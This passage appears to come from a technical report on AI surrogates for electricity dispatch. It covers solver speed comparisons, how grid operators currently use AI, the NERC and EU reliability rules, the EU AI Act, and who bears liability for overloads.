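Exact and near-exact solvers are also getting faster, partly because newer algorithms can use GPUs. These are some of the results from 2025 and 2026:

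| Problem | Size | Conventional solver | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC SCOPF, 256 outages | 500 buses | 186 min | 2.8 min |
| AC SCOPF, 16 outages | 2,869 buses | 12.9 min | 3.8 min |
| Unit commitment over 48 hours, average | 6,049 buses | 29.4 min | 10.2 min |
| Unit commitment over 48 hours, longest | 6,049 buses | 42 min | 14 min |
| Unit commitment without a network | Over 20,000 generators | About 20 s | About 10 s |
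| Unit commitment with AC network limits | 20,000 buses | – | About 7 min |

The first two rows come from *An Augmented Lagrangian Method on GPU for Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*. On the 500-bus grid, the GPU method was 65 times faster than the conventional solver. The paper marks the conventional solver's run as a failure, although it ended at the same cost. The GPU method did not converge for a 2,000-bus grid with only 16 outages, and the paper describes its convergence on larger grids as inconsistent. The tests covered only representative outages and left out any that no dispatch could withstand.

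The 48-hour results are from Sharadga and colleagues, who ran a commercial solver with and without a GPU. Part of the GPU's speedup came from how they first ran the conventional version, which waited for other parallel algorithms to finish after one had found the answer. Without that delay, the GPU's average speedup fell from 2.9 times to 1.9 times. On the 4,224-bus grid with an eight-hour horizon, the GPU version was slower.

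Running both versions at once and stopping when either finished gave the best results. On a second set of 48-hour cases for the 6,049-bus grid, this cut the longest solve from almost two hours to 29 minutes. Across all grids and horizons in that set, one of the 59 cases remained unsolved after two hours.

*Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment With Economic Horizons* (Regev, Brody and colleagues, 2026) reports the 10-second result. Its method lets the on/off decisions take values between 0 and 1, then rounds them. *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment with Topological Constraints* (2026) extends the approach to the AC network and reports the seven-minute result. In the same tests, the commercial solver Gurobi found no feasible solution for a 100-bus system within 15 minutes. This version of the method has no proven limit on how far its answer can be from the optimum.

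None of these results covers the preventive problem with automatic generator response on thousands of buses. To solve the 6,515-bus version within four minutes, a solver would need to be about 40 times faster than the exact algorithm on average, and 385 times faster in the worst case. A 65-fold speedup on a different problem suggests that the average target is achievable, but the worst case looks much harder.

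Speed is already a weak reason to use a surrogate for simpler problems. In *GPU-Accelerated DCOPF using Gradient-Based Optimization*, Rafiei and Chevalier (2024) used Gurobi on an Apple M2 Pro chip to solve a 10,000-bus DC dispatch problem without outages in 10 seconds. Their GPU method took 1.85 seconds, but it returns a lower bound on the cost instead of a dispatch. Both fit easily within a five-minute interval. For line outages alone, Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi's small fixed set of constraints takes milliseconds.

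Electricity markets need prices as well as a dispatch, and calculating the prices may require a second optimisation. *Scarcity Pricing for State-of-Charge Management in Real-Time Markets Under Intra-Day Uncertainty* (2026) describes how PJM calculates real-time prices after the dispatch, in a separate pricing program. A surrogate that replaced only the dispatch calculation would leave that program running in every interval, so the operator would save less time than a comparison of dispatch times suggests.

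So a surrogate has a strong speed advantage in studies with thousands of scenarios. It also has one in five-minute dispatch that includes generator response and AC limits on a large grid, as long as exact solvers remain too slow for it. This second advantage may not last, so a buyer should repeat the comparison with current solvers before each contract renewal.

Conventional optimisation may also deliver some of the improvement in dispatch. One talk on FERC's agenda, by staff of Hitachi Energy, Raptrix Power and the New York ISO, is about a framework that schedules reserves according to grid conditions and available transmission capacity. It includes requirements that keep flows within limits after a generator or line outage. The framework addresses a weakness of fixed reserves without using a neural network.

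### What grid operators use

Most of the AI that grid operators describe is for forecasting. At the FERC conference in July 2026, MISO's staff presented a neural network that combines load forecasts from several suppliers, giving more weight to those that have been accurate in similar hours. On historical data, it cut the average error by 14% and the error at peak hours by more than 40%. MISO was still assessing it. A wrong load forecast can lead to a poor dispatch, but the dispatch program and the security check still run after the forecast is made.

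The most developed example in system operations is a tool that reviews outage requests. The California ISO receives more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or lines out of service. Khuhro, an executive at the software company OATI, reports that a set of AI agents OATI built with the California ISO is in production there and analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. California ISO's *2025 Year in Review* calls the collaboration a pilot, which may reflect an earlier stage. The tool reviews planned maintenance and does not set generator outputs.

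Other American operators are more tentative. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning can support operators with real-time recommendations. PJM (2024) concluded from its own experiments that AI has enormous potential but that the benefits will take time. RTO Insider describes MISO's machine-learning risk predictor as "a work in progress" in its coverage of MISO's fall 2025 operations.

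Argonne's *Artificial intelligence for improved grid operations and planning* describes a method that learns from past unit commitment solutions and solves new cases about 12 times faster. Argonne says that tests of an early version at MISO were successful, which brings learned methods closer to the market software, though not yet to daily use on this evidence. The method helps a solver, which is the second role above.

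The project closest to AI dispatch is in Great Britain. *The Volta programme*, by the national system operator NESO, describes its partnership with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, to bring AI into the control room. Latief (2025), in *UK's NESO partners with Alphabet's Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project*, reports that the project aims to improve dispatch optimisation. But NESO (2025) calls the Volta work prototypes. The UK government's *Interim AI adoption plan* similarly presents an AI trained to be the "world's most experienced control room operator" as something the country could create, and lists forecasting, asset performance and planning as current uses of AI.

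In continental Europe, much of the work concerns advice on switching lines and moving generation to relieve overloads. TenneT has deployed GridOptions, a tool that gives its operators recommendations. LF Energy, an open-source foundation, hosts a project called AINETUS for similar decisions and describes its tools as extending operators' judgment, not replacing it. The stated scope of the EU research project AI4REALNET goes beyond advice. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project studies three levels of control, the last of which is full control by AI.

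None of these statements describes a neural network that sets generator outputs in live operation. One may exist, since operators don't publish everything they run, but a buyer in late 2026 has no public operating record of a dispatch surrogate to rely on.

### Reliability rules in the United States

NERC's reliability standards, which are mandatory in the United States, set requirements for the state of the grid and its assessment, whichever method computes the dispatch. TOP-001 requires each transmission operator to ensure that a Real-time Assessment takes place at least once every 30 minutes, and IRO-008 requires the same of reliability coordinators, which oversee wider areas. The assessment uses real-time data to evaluate present conditions and those that would follow a contingency, taking account of load, generation, outages, ratings and protection systems.

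Another standard, FAC-011, covers the method for setting operating limits. Before an outage, flows should be within normal ratings, though some temporary use of emergency ratings is allowed. The flows calculated for each single contingency must be within emergency ratings, and the operator must have enough time to bring them back down. An overload that would appear only after an outage is therefore a violation even before the outage happens. The triangle's 156 MW dispatch would break this rule if its 150 MW limits were also the highest emergency ratings.

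When an assessment finds such a case, TOP-001 requires the operator to start its correction plan. Some limits protect against instability or cascading failures over a wide area, and operators may exceed these for 30 minutes at most.

An assessment every 30 minutes is too infrequent to be the surrogate's only check, because the operator could issue five more dispatches before the next assessment. Operators need both this assessment, which examines the grid's present state, and the check in the time budget, which examines a dispatch before they issue it.

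A neural network could do some of the assessment too, but it would have to meet TOP-010, which requires operators to have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis in their assessments, showing that quality to control-room staff, and dealing with problems. A learned screener with an unknown rate of missed overloads would be hard to defend under such a procedure.

There is much less guidance specific to AI. FERC's 2026 conference discussed AI in market and planning software, but a conference agenda does not create requirements. RTO Insider reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has published guidance to help utilities integrate AI into operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Utilities can use that guidance when they buy a surrogate, but they still have to meet the NERC requirements.

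### Contingency analysis in the European Union

The EU's System Operation Guideline, a binding regulation from 2017, requires transmission operators to run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes to determine the state of their grid. Each operator's list of contingencies must cover those in neighbouring grids that could endanger its own. The list includes ordinary contingencies, such as the loss of one line, and exceptional ones, in which several elements fail from a common cause.

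The Guideline lets an operator rely on remedial actions after a failure if it can prepare and carry them out in time, so the dispatch need not be strictly preventive. With the 15-minute rating of 180 MW from the earlier example, the triangle's 156 MW dispatch could comply if the operator had such an action ready. A surrogate for a European operator therefore needs a specification that lists the permitted remedial actions. Otherwise it will produce dispatches that are more expensive than the rules require.

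### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that these duties will apply from December 2, 2027, after an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

It is unclear whether a dispatch surrogate is a safety component under the EU AI Act. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An insecure dispatch could lead to a blackout, so a surrogate that issues dispatches unchecked seems to meet the second condition. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure and are not needed for it to function. Since a grid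 cannot function without a dispatch, a neural network that screens for overloads is, on that reading, more clearly a safety component than one that proposes the dispatch.

Whether the surrogate performs a safety function also depends on its role. If it only supplies a starting point to an exact solver, a failure slows the solve but endangers nobody. If its dispatch goes to the generators after a full check, the supplier can argue that the check, rather than the surrogate, performs the safety function. An operator who plans to remove the check would find that argument much harder to make.

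For a high-risk system, the supplier must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, document the system, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. For electricity supply, the supplier generally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a declaration of conformity is not evidence of independent testing. The grid operator must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign trained people to oversee it. An operator that builds its own surrogate has both sets of duties.

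Most of these records would be useful even if the Act turns out not to apply. For each interval, the log should contain the inputs, the surrogate version, the predicted dispatch, the check result, any repair, and the dispatch the operator issued.

### Who answers for an overload

Under the NERC standards, registered organisations are responsible for compliance, and a software supplier that sells a transmission operator a surrogate doesn't take over the operator's duties. After the 2011 blackout, the Imperial Irrigation District, which owned the Coachella Valley transformers, agreed to a $12 million civil penalty in a settlement with FERC and NERC. In the EU, the transmission operator also remains responsible for contingency analysis and remedial actions.

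Whether the operator can recover losses from the supplier depends on the contract and the cause. If the operator issued a dispatch from the surrogate that had failed the check, the supplier has a good defence. If the supplier left an outage off the contingency list without saying so, the operator has a strong claim. If the rating was wrong, the equipment owner may be at fault, because owners are responsible for determining ratings. The contract should refer to the written specification and state who maintains each list, who approves retraining, and who pays when a dispatch within the tested range causes an overload.

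Control-room staff need real authority to reject a dispatch, but their approval is a weak safeguard by itself. Nobody can review 684 generator outputs in the 60 seconds allowed, but a person can review a short display of the worst post-outage flow, the largest changes since the last interval and any check that did not finish. If staff get less than that, the organisation should not treat their approval as evidence that the dispatch was secure.
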